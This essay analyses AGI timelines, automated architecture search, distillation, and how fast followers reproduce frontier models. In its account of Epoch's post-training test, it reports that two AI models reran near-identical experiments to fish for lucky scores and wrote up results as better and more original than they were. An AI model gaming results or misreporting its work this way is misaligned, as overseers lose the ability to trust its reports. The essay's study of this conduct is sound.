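*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system in which language models propose a design, write the code, run the training and analyze the result. It ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet, an established human design. The group tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, counted 105 as state of the art, and trained five at 1.3 billion. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours. On average over 14 tests, the best design scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet, while Mamba2, a strong human design, scored 0.34 points higher than DeltaNet.

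Some readers found the paper's original title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, boastful and suspected that the winning designs had been lucky. The paper's figures justify some of this doubt. The best design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the eight accuracy tests used during the search, but by only 0.25 on six new tests. The five finalists also needed 42% to 99% more memory than DeltaNet and trained 18% to 32% more slowly, so their lead would shrink or disappear at equal training time. A third of each design's score during the search came from a language model's opinion of qualities such as elegance and novelty.

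The search also relied mostly on existing ideas. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the source of each idea. It rated 6.6% of the ideas in the 105 best designs as original, compared with 10.1% overall. The best designs mostly combined familiar parts such as gates and convolutions. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) identifies a similar problem in other systems, whose proposals often follow a narrow set of patterns from the models' training data.

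Liu and colleagues got a better result with far fewer experiments. They gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering and dynamical systems, and let them build on each other's results. After 80 rounds and 63 trained models, the agents found CFDN, which adds a small shared memory to GDN2's main one. At 1.3 billion parameters and equal compute, CFDN beat the three human designs in every category. Its lead over GDN2 ranged from 0.4 to 1.9 points on the accuracy measures.

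In the last step of that search, one agent produced CFDN by reversing the order in which an earlier version updated its two memories, a change that a list of components would not show. The earlier version updated the main memory first, which improved text prediction but weakened common sense and retrieval. A separate search that rewarded only text prediction found a design that did better on one of the two prediction tests and worse on everything else, so the results of automated search depend heavily on what its designers choose to measure. The agents could change only the recurrent memory, while the network's depth, width and feed-forward layers stayed fixed.

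Redesigning a model's architecture does not always help. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), an agent's search over architectures made results worse for molecules written as text. The paper's explanation is that the existing architecture was already adequate. But the models had under 9 million parameters and trained for five minutes each, so the finding might not hold for large models.

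*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a training method, which is harder than rearranging a layer. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to find a post-training method that would beat SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), a strong existing method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for either model to have seen it.

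Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after correcting for how much its method slowed training. It apparently did this by copying methods it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better and more original than they were.

Epoch then tested models that already knew about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt it and got the highest score, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failures. Neither matched the original paper's performance, even though both had a description of a working method. That makes this test more relevant to step 3 than the failure to invent something, but it covers only one method, and the models worked alone.

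Models do much better when people have already published many useful techniques and the score is easy to measure. According to Build Fast with AI's *AI news today August 24 2026*, Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between a baseline and the human record in a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps. Dozens of people had built that record over several months. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that some contributions to this kind of contest are more fundamental than others. Muon, which came from people working on the same small model, cut training time by 21% by itself.

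OpenAI has also used a model to do a complete stage of real development. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol post-trained Luna from a fairly vague prompt. But Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a November test of 25 machine learning research problems in which all five models, given 12 hours and access to fast GPUs, fell below the target.

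AI systems can already do much of the combining and tuning, at least where a quick test measures success. If the components are sufficient, this should shorten the path from a known design space to a finished design. Automation helps less with abilities that take months to test, such as continual learning. AI as Normal Technology also lists limited compute and slow real-world experiments as possible limits on progress, even if agents become better researchers.

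### Signs that a design is nearly finished

The Wrights' progress between 1901 and 1903 suggests three signs outsiders can look for: the builders can predict performance before they build, they know why failures happen, and further gains come only from tuning.

Developers of language models can predict some things very well. OpenAI forecast the final loss of GPT-4 from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But loss measures how well a model predicts text. MiniMax found that models that look equal on benchmarks can still differ in reasoning, and Epoch found that they can differ on real work. A developer close to AGI should be able to predict, before training a model, roughly how well it will learn an unfamiliar job over several months, but no developer has published such a forecast.

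Engineers usually find the causes of training failures, as they did with the duplicated seeds and the growing attention scores. They understand behavioral failures less well. Fable 5 described its repeated runs in Epoch's experiment as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," and Owen and Bye still can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Knowing the cause doesn't always provide a remedy, either. Researchers have known for decades why networks forget old skills when they learn new ones, but deployed models still can't learn continually.

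Most recent changes to the transformer's layers have been tuning that brought small gains or saved compute. But training models to reason brought large gains from 2024 onward, and developers began to release larger open models with looped layers only in November 2026. These signs suggest that the transformer is close to a finished design for predicting text, but that today's systems are not close to one for AGI. Even if all gains came from tuning, that would not by itself show that the design was finished, because gains also shrink when a design approaches its limits. For example, researchers were still improving LSTMs by careful tuning in 2017, the year the transformer appeared.

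## Who can reproduce a design once it is known

Step 5 of the argument is that once one developer has AGI, others can reproduce it. "Reproduce" can mean three things. Another developer may arrive at the same design independently. It may learn that the design works and then rebuild it. Or it may copy the finished system by training on its outputs (distillation) or stealing its weights.

| Event | Ideas | Skilled people | Data | Compute |
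| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent arrival | All of them, plus enough confidence to pay for a full-size test | Researchers who can find what is missing, and engineers who can train at scale | Its own | The final training run and every experiment, dead ends included |
| Rebuilding | The knowledge that it works; published details shorten the search | Engineers who have trained large models before | Its own, of a similar kind | The final run and fewer experiments |
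| Distillation | Little about how the original was made | Engineers who can train a model | The original's outputs, on top of ordinary training text | Enough to train a base model, then somewhat less than the original needed |
| Theft of the weights | None | Intruders or insiders, and engineers to run the model | None | Only enough to run it |

Convergence matters mainly when developers work independently, because two developers who search the same short list of designs are likely to pick the same one. It matters less for a developer rebuilding an existing system, who already knows which design to aim for, or for someone stealing a system, who doesn't need to know the design at all.

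Someone who steals an AI system or downloads an open-weight model can run it but may be unable to train its successor. None of the 16 notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full recipe for its training data.

### How long reproduction has taken

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, examines how GPT-3's abilities spread after OpenAI published the model in May 2020. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) covers two later cases: AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

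| Original | Follower | Time | What the follower knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | DeepMind's Gopher, a better model | 7 months | A published paper |
| GPT-3 | Meta's OPT-175B, a deliberate replica | 23 months | A published paper and public training software |
| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold, by academics, somewhat worse | About 7 months | An outline of the architecture |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 months | That it worked, and how it behaved |

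A replica of GPT-3 took 23 months, three times as long as a better model from DeepMind. DeepMind already had the engineers, the data and the chips, but according to Cottier, it and Google had not realized how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. The 23 months also reflect a lack of interest as well as difficulty, because few developers want an exact copy. Most of the models that resembled GPT-3 came from developers who changed a known method slightly and got something comparable or better.

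Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including $12 million on the final training run. Meta spent less to reproduce it, about $6 million including $1.7 million on the final run, partly because newer chips did more work for the money. By these estimates, even with a paper to follow, Meta spent two and a half times as much on experiments and failed attempts as on the final run. Compute was the main obstacle for followers, and expertise came next. Cottier thinks that in 2022 a team with $10 million for computing could have reproduced GPT-3 with about four people who had two years of relevant experience between them. With $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories could have done it, because they wasted less compute and got it more cheaply than anyone else.

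None of these followers developed the design independently. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another developer would have taken about six months to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it. His 90% range is 1 to 18 months.

The academics who built RoseTTAFold had less information about AlphaFold 2 than Meta did, because DeepMind published the details on the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. By Epoch's rough estimate, RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute.

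OpenAI released its first reasoning models on September 12, 2024. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out the following January. Other developers followed within months. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks after the announcement. However, OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real lags were longer than the public dates suggest.

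This record probably makes reproduction look easier than it is, because successes are easier to find than failures. In one known failure, EleutherAI, an independent research group, tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by late 2022. The groups that succeeded were also unusually well equipped. Cottier is 85% confident that in GPT-3's first two years, nobody built a similar model without the involvement of a machine learning company that had over $10 million.

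### How much of the leaders' advantage is secret

If the leading developers owed their position mainly to secret methods, step 2 of the argument would be in trouble, because the components of the best systems would not be public. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they had its training compute *C* and its score *y* on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for lucky guesses. They fitted

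ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀ *C* + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at a score of 50% and has no upper limit. On the right, δ depends on the model's release date and captures progress that all developers share, ν is the developer's own efficiency, or "secret sauce," and ε is whatever is specific to the model.

The estimate for β was 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other effect by β gives the equivalent increase in compute, as a power of ten. At equal compute, models from the last third of the period had log-odds about 0.69 higher than those from the first third. Since 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, shared progress had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute.

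Developers differed by more than that. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the average small developer, and Microsoft and Nvidia, the most efficient companies, used it about 60 times as efficiently. The study's headline figure of up to 61 comes from this comparison and applies mainly to smaller models. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, perhaps because some were specialized or experimental.

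Compute mattered far more than anything else at the frontier. The best score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- |
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| The developer's own efficiency | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the model | −1.3 |
| **Total (rounded)** | **+2.5** |

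Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later model's to compute. They summarize this as 80–90% at the frontier.

These percentages are less certain than they look because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. The study uses an outsider's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which is eight times Epoch AI's own speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model from xAI. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much, the increase in compute would account for 2.1 of the 2.5 points instead of 2.9. The group repeated its analysis without such estimates and still found that compute was the main cause.

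The regression also assumes that compute helps small and large models equally. In a separate regression on 61 large models from major developers, Mertens and colleagues found a β of only 0.47. At that rate, 5,000 times the compute would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 points (roughly 70%), and shared progress would be worth a factor of about 50. Compute would still be the largest single cause, but by a smaller margin.

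The study's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too uncertain to show how much secret sauce each company has. The estimate for OpenAI corresponds to an advantage of about a factor of 10, but the standard error is nearly as large as the estimate, so the true advantage could be nothing or far more than 10. Some of the efficiency at other companies may come from compute used elsewhere, because the study counts the use of a stronger "teacher" model as secret sauce. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, one of the study's examples of efficiency, is a cut-down version of a larger model, and its compute figure roughly matches what the retraining alone used, without the larger model's original training.

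The data end in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, because nobody could measure the compute they use while reasoning. With these models included, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. The main results also come from a single benchmark. On a mathematics test, compute's share at the frontier was lower, at 73–75%, and shared progress was worth a factor of 11. Since 2025, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, and no comparable study covers that period.

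With those limits, the study supports step 2 for the language models of early 2025. The leaders' advantage was mostly compute, and a 7.5-fold gain for everyone suggests that good methods spread. The study provides no evidence about components that AGI may need and language models don't have.

The same result weakens step 5, because if scale produces most of the frontier's performance, a developer that knows every component still can't match the leaders without similar compute. The 41-fold spread is another reason for caution, since it means that even a company with full access to its own methods gets very different results from one model to the next.

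### Making up for ten times less compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI asked whether such companies could make up the difference by inventing better methods, imitating the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs. Each approach closes the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one.

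Inventing new designs is probably harder for developers with less compute and money. Developers need compute to test ideas, and most of the leading laboratories' compute goes on experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Some inventions, like the transformer, save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, which favors developers who can afford large runs. However, a shortage of chips pushes companies to use compute efficiently, and DeepSeek has produced several methods that others use.

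Imitation helps followers somewhat more than leaders, but leaders can copy too, especially from open models. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy finished methods.

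Distillation helps followers most. In its original form, the student model learns from all of the teacher model's probabilities. If the teacher gives "cup" 70%, "glass" 25% and "mug" 5%, the student learns all three numbers. A competitor usually sees only the teacher's text, so it collects many answers and trains its own model on them.

DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones by training models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch also considered Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it can account for at most that sixfold saving. From this patchy evidence, Epoch guesses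 that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold.

Epoch's guess and the regression by Mertens and colleagues together give a rough idea of what this means for scores. Suppose the leader scores 80%. A follower with a tenth of the compute and the same methods would score about 64%. If distillation made its compute go four times as far, the gap would shrink from tenfold to 2.5-fold, and the follower would score about 75%. (The fourfold saving is only an example, and the regression covers models up to early 2025.)

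Distillation also has limits that matter for AGI. It requires a teacher that outsiders can use, and a company with AGI could keep the system to itself or sell access only to customers it trusts. Outsiders also need a decent base model to train, and they usually have to do their own reinforcement learning. Distillation passes on what the teacher has learned, but it may not pass on how the teacher learns. If continual learning sets the first AGI apart, a model trained on its answers might gain much of its knowledge but not its ability to learn a new job.

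### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The company's statement, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), calls distillation widely used and legitimate but objects to the breach of its terms and regional restrictions. The law and policy site Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

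Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone may have gathered 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek needed for its smaller models. That much data could improve a finished base model but not replace one, because pretraining uses trillions of tokens.

It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. Just Security concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. Distillation could be the main reason Chinese models stay close to the frontier, or one factor among several. Epoch's estimate of a several-fold saving fits better with distillation being one factor among several,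 because it leaves part of a tenfold gap unexplained. But the estimate is rough, and if distillation saves that much, Reuters is right that it could weaken American limits on chip sales.

### How far behind the followers are

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka calculates that Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

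Other measures give longer lags:

- On its own index of capabilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.
- Mozilla found 4.4 months, using data on how long a task models can complete.
- In cybersecurity the lag is six to seven months, as Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports for Epoch.
- An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models*, found four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

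The difference between public and private test results suggests that open models do best on tests their developers could practice for, and distillation may encourage this. These figures also compare only public releases. A leading laboratory may have had a model of the same quality for months before releasing one, so open models are probably further behind the leaders' private models.

A lag of three to ten months is short by the standards of most industries and is the best evidence for step 5. But it applies to a few well-funded companies, such as Moonshot and Amazon, and a university or a small state might not be able to follow the frontier as closely. We also can't infer from a lag on ordinary language models how long it would take to catch up with someone who had found a missing idea and kept it private.

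### The comparison with nuclear weapons

People who think AGI will spread sometimes compare it to the atomic bomb, whose basic physics has been public for decades. The Nth Country Experiment seems to support them. In 1964 Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from public sources, and a third joined later. The experiment ended in 1967 with a design that the physicists considered credible without a test, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the surviving documents.

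The quality of the design is uncertain because government reviewers removed most of the technical content before releasing the report. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, notes that Livermore's calculations disagreed with the physicists' numbers, and that the laboratory's critics thought the confidence in the design was unwarranted. He saw no evidence that the design would have worked as intended, apart from a remark that one participant remembered decades later. Documents released since then weaken his case somewhat. In briefings after the experiment, the project's editor, James Frank, described it as a success, and a State Department notice called the design workable, though neither gives details that an outsider could check.

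Even if the experiment fully succeeded, it would show less than people often conclude from it. The participants knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also produced only a design on paper, and the National Security Archive still regards access to nuclear material as the main barrier to building a weapon.

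Step 3 of the argument for AGI says that only combining, scaling and tuning remain. Physicists once thought much the same about the atomic bomb. According to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by MacKenzie and Spinardi, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. Their 1995 paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people pass on by working together and can hardly write down. If all the experienced designers died without successors, a country that wanted the bomb again would partly have to reinvent it.

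Their best example is the Soviet bomb. A spy at Los Alamos gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. The Soviet project had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but it still took four years to copy the design, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the original, also took longer than the Americans. Part of the Soviet delay came from producing fissile material in a country ruined by war, so tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude weapon fairly quickly.

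AI developers also rely on tacit knowledge, like that of the engineers who caught the duplicated random seeds. But it spreads much more easily in AI than in weapons design, because researchers change employers freely, share software, and can test many ideas in hours on small models. AI systems now do much of the engineering, so a follower may be able to buy some of the skill it lacks. Rebuilding a known design took years for the bomb but has taken months in AI, at least for followers that already had good engineers.

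The difference is even greater with theft, because someone who steals a bomb's blueprint still has to build the bomb, while someone who steals a model's weights already has the working model. Developers who worry about AGI spreading therefore have reason to guard a finished system's weights more closely than a description of its architecture.

Compute is the scarce physical input for AI, roughly as nuclear material is for weapons. But the computing needed for a given result quickly gets cheaper. The final training run for Meta's replica of GPT-3 cost about a seventh of what OpenAI's had cost two years earlier. The need for compute therefore delays followers from reproducing a fixed design by only a few years, though it can hold them back for longer if the leaders' own models keep growing.

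### A design that needs little compute

If AGI comes from the converged design, the ideas will be widely known, but the training run will probably be so large that only developers with a great deal of money could follow quickly. AGI from a design that nobody has found yet could spread widely once the design is known. This differs from the usual view, which takes convergence as a sign that AGI will spread and doubt about convergence as a sign that it will stay rare or far off.

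The brain-like AGI that Byrnes expects, for instance, might take only about $200,000 of computing to train. At the same price per operation, a training run the size of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would cost about $330 million. Thousands of organizations could pay $200,000 but very few could pay $330 million, so once the low-compute design was public, far more people could reproduce it than could reproduce today's frontier models.

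A design that takes little compute to train might still take a lot to discover, because researchers may have to try thousands of variants first. It might also need skills that few people have. And a large company could copy it as easily as a small one, then run it on a thousand times as many chips. If performance improved with scale, the richest developers would keep their lead, even though many others had a weaker AGI.

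Chip limits would do little to stop others from reproducing such a design, so developers would have to rely on secrecy. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind its Gopher paper for nine, and he thinks the delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models. But in the cases he studied, publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up the followers most. A company that announced AGI on modest hardware would tell every competitor that a low-compute design exists, even if it published nothing about how the system works.

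## Putting a probability on the claim

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the common inference that AGI must be far off if it needs a new paradigm. He asks how large the missing idea would have to be and how long ago researchers last had one that large. The transformer was nine years old, so he expects a comparable idea in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it takes three years or less. For an idea as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expects a wait of about 16 years, with a 25% chance that it takes five or less.

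If his method works, a forecaster who doubts step 4 of the argument (that AGI needs no further major idea) can still estimate how long the wait will be.

### Where the figures come from

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted so far. He illustrates it with a geyser. A visitor who knows only when the geyser last erupted should expect a long wait if that was 100,000 years ago and a short one if it was ten minutes ago.

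Suppose the last idea of a given size came *t* years ago. If we have no clue how far we are through the gap before the next one, the fraction *u* of the gap that has passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The whole gap lasts *t*/*u* years. The next idea arrives within *y* years if *t*/*u* is at most *t* + *y*, which means that *u* is at least *t*/(*t* + *y*). The chance of that is

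1 − *t*/(*t* + *y*) = *y*/(*t* + *y*)

The chance reaches one half when *y* = *t* and one quarter when *y* = *t*/3. With *t* = 9, it reaches one half at 9 years and one quarter at 3 years. With *t* = 16, it does so at 16 years and about 5 years.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, reach the same formula another way. They assume that events happen at a constant but unknown average rate, and choose starting beliefs about the rate that don't depend on whether time is measured in days or years. Their version also covers cases with several past events. If *S* events have happened in the *T* years since the first of them, the chance of no more in the next *y* years is (1 + *y*/*T*)^(−*S*). They warn that the rule is too optimistic when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

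The nine-year wait is a median. The same formula gives a 10% chance that the wait exceeds 81 years, and the average wait is infinite, as one reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out. Some versions of Lindy's law use the average instead. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien technology might last, assumes that the average remaining lifetime is proportional to age. If the average remaining wait equals the time already elapsed, the chance of a new idea within five years of today is 59%, compared with 36% in Alexander's version. A forecast based on "about as long again" therefore needs to specify whether it means the median or the average.

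### Which events to count

Several readers objected that the answer depends on when you ask. In 2018, a year after the transformer, the rule would have predicted the next paradigm in one more year. In 2007, 40 years after the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers), it would have predicted a wait of another 40 years, but deep learning took off three years later.

Other readers replied that the errors balance out, which is true only if forecasters ask at random moments. During the 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010, forecasting that the wait would last as long again gave a date that was too early until mid-1988 and too late after that. People ask about the next breakthrough most often when the last one is recent, so their forecasts will tend to be too early.

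Alexander replied that he would give recent breakthroughs more weight because the pace may have changed. That is reasonable, but it adds an assumption about AI to a rule he recommends for conditions of "true ignorance."

Readers also questioned his list of landmarks. It runs from neural networks in the 1950s through the multi-layer perceptron, deep learning and the transformer to chatbots in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024, but leaves out backpropagation, which became well known in 1986. One reader considered the transformer a clever improvement on earlier networks rather than a paradigm, while another thought reasoning models counted as one. The table applies the formulas to different choices of landmarks, with 1958 as the date of the first neural networks.

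| Events counted | Chance of another within five years | Median wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning only | 71% | 2 years |
| Transformer only | 36% | 9 years |
| All six of Alexander's landmarks | 35% | 8 years |
| Alexander's landmarks up to the transformer, plus backpropagation | 30% | 10 years |
| Alexander's landmarks up to the transformer | 25% | 13 years |
| Deep learning only | 24% | 16 years |
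| Multi-layer perceptron only | 8% | 59 years |

Adding older events makes only a modest difference. The size of the missing idea matters far more, and forecasters can't get it from the rule. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs a change as large as the one that produced reasoning models should expect it soon, while one who thinks researchers must replace everything since 1967 should expect to wait decades.

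### Whether the search is speeding up

The rule assumes that the search continues at the same pace, but Alexander expects it to speed up. He grants that ideas may get harder to find, but says growing fields usually make up for this by adding researchers. He adds that the AI field has grown exceptionally fast and will soon have AI systems to help. He therefore treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait.

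The formula can account for a change in pace. If the search runs *k* times as fast as it has since the last idea, the next *y* years count as *ky* years, and the chance becomes *ky*/(*t* + *ky*). For a transformer-sized idea, doubling the pace raises the five-year chance from 36% to 53%, and halving it lowers the chance to 22%.

As an illustration, suppose that four times as many people work on AI over the next five years as worked on it, on average, over the past nine. They won't make progress four times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a conservative estimate that 100 times the research effort speeds research up about 30-fold, which by the same exponent makes fourfold effort worth a factor of 2.8. Ideas also get harder to find. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, cite earlier findings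 that research productivity in general halved about every 13 years before language models gave it a boost. Over the seven years between the midpoints of the two periods, that reduces 2.8 to 1.9, and the chance comes to 52%. (The two corrections may partly overlap, in which case it is a little higher.)

But the extra researchers help only if they look in the right places. Lu and colleagues analyzed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and measured how unequally attention was spread across the papers' main keywords, on a scale from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one keyword gets all of it). The score hardly changed until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. Of the 918,862 times researchers switched fields, 54% were moves into AI. After each breakthrough, new ideas surged and then declined more steeply than after the previous breakthrough.

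If the number of people looking outside the current paradigm has not grown, the pace is 0.69 and the five-year chance is 28%. That may be too pessimistic, because a new paradigm can start with a handful of people. The evidence is also indirect, because Lu and colleagues count each noun that appears regularly in abstracts as an idea, and this method can't distinguish a new paradigm from a fashionable word. They also say that too few years have passed since 2022 to draw a definite conclusion about language models.

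AI assistance could matter more than the number of people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate very roughly that each point a model gains on Epoch AI's capabilities index makes AI research 9% more productive. At that rate, ten points would make it 2.4 times as productive. The gain would have to be 15% per point for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, and they think it is rising. *From AGI to ASI* goes further, suggesting that with hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, the growing difficulty of research might be "only a minor friction."

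AI research help may be less useful for finding a major idea than for refining known ones. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (March 2026) reports that research agents combined and refined existing techniques well but rarely produced new concepts, and often patched a flawed approach when they needed a different one. Models have since contributed to major mathematical results, so newer ones may be better at finding new ideas.

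When Tom Davidson forecast AGI itself in Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, he had to choose a unit for measuring the search. Laplace's rule, the traditional one for such problems, would have given the founders of AI in 1956 a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson used history to choose a much lower first-year chance, about 1 in 300. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researchers' working years and 15% counting growth in computing. These estimates date from 2021 and don't account for how capable AI has since become, but they show how much the choice of unit matters. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* adds that all such rules treat attempts as independent, whereas each attempt at AI builds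 on earlier ones.

### From an idea to a working system

ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, and that a laboratory could now train a promising new design at full size almost at once. One reader answered that OpenAI also spent those years on research, much of which has to happen in sequence, and guessed that getting to ChatGPT would have taken at least a couple of years even with today's computers. Others noted that developers have designed their newest chips for transformers. If development takes two of the next five years, the idea has to arrive in the first three, and the chance falls from 36% to 25%.

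A lack of funding could also cause a delay. A reader argued that language models get nearly all the investment, so a new paradigm would have to prove itself in universities first. Alexander agreed that a new paradigm is more likely to come from universities, but said that investors often fund strange ideas. Another reader listed four researchers, including Sutskever and LeCun, who had each raised over $1 billion for startups outside the mainstream.

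Alexander also expects that if progress from scaling stalls, the leading laboratories will try the proposals they already have and find a replacement within months. This is the weakest part of his argument. A reader observed that nothing guarantees a new paradigm when the old one runs out, and Alexander's own list has a 43-year gap.

We can roughly check the waiting-time rule against a reply to *Foom and Doom 1*, in which one of Byrnes's critics thought that cheaper computing and more investment should not by themselves put the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%. The rule gives a 53% chance of an idea as large as the transformer in that time, and a 38% chance of one as large as deep learning. These figures are compatible with the critic's, because an idea can arrive well before anyone makes it work.

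### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the known ideas suffice for AGI. This input is an illustration, as are all those below that don't come from the rule. If an idea is missing and it is about as large as the transformer, it has a 5/14 chance of arriving within five years. The chance that researchers then have every idea they need is

0.50 + 0.50 × 5/14 ≈ 0.68

If the missing idea is as large as deep learning, the chance that it arrives falls from 5/14 to 5/21, and the result is 0.62. If two transformer-sized ideas are missing, the chance that both arrive is (5/14)², or 13%, and the result is 0.56. If only one transformer-sized idea is missing, lowering the 50% to 30% gives 0.55, and raising it to 70% gives 0.81.

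These figures are separate from the probability of step 4, which is still 50%. They also aren't forecasts of AGI, because someone still has to turn the ideas into a finished design and train it. The next table adds the chance that someone does this, and the chance that another developer reproduces the result within two years. Both chances are lower when an idea is missing, because it may be discovered late in the period and its owner may keep it secret.

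| | Known ideas suffice | An idea is missing but arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of this case | 50% | 18% |
| Someone then builds AGI within the five years | 60% | 30% |
| Another developer then reproduces it within two years | 80% | 60% |
| **AGI within five years, by this route** | **30%** | **5%** |
| **AGI that another developer reproduces** | **24%** | **3%** |

The probability falls from 68% for having the ideas to 35% for AGI and 27% for AGI that spreads to at least one other developer. Step 5 assumes AGI exists, so its probability here is 27/35, or 77%. Followers have reproduced earlier advances within months to two years, so 80% is plausible for a well-funded rival. The figure should be much lower for a university or a small state.

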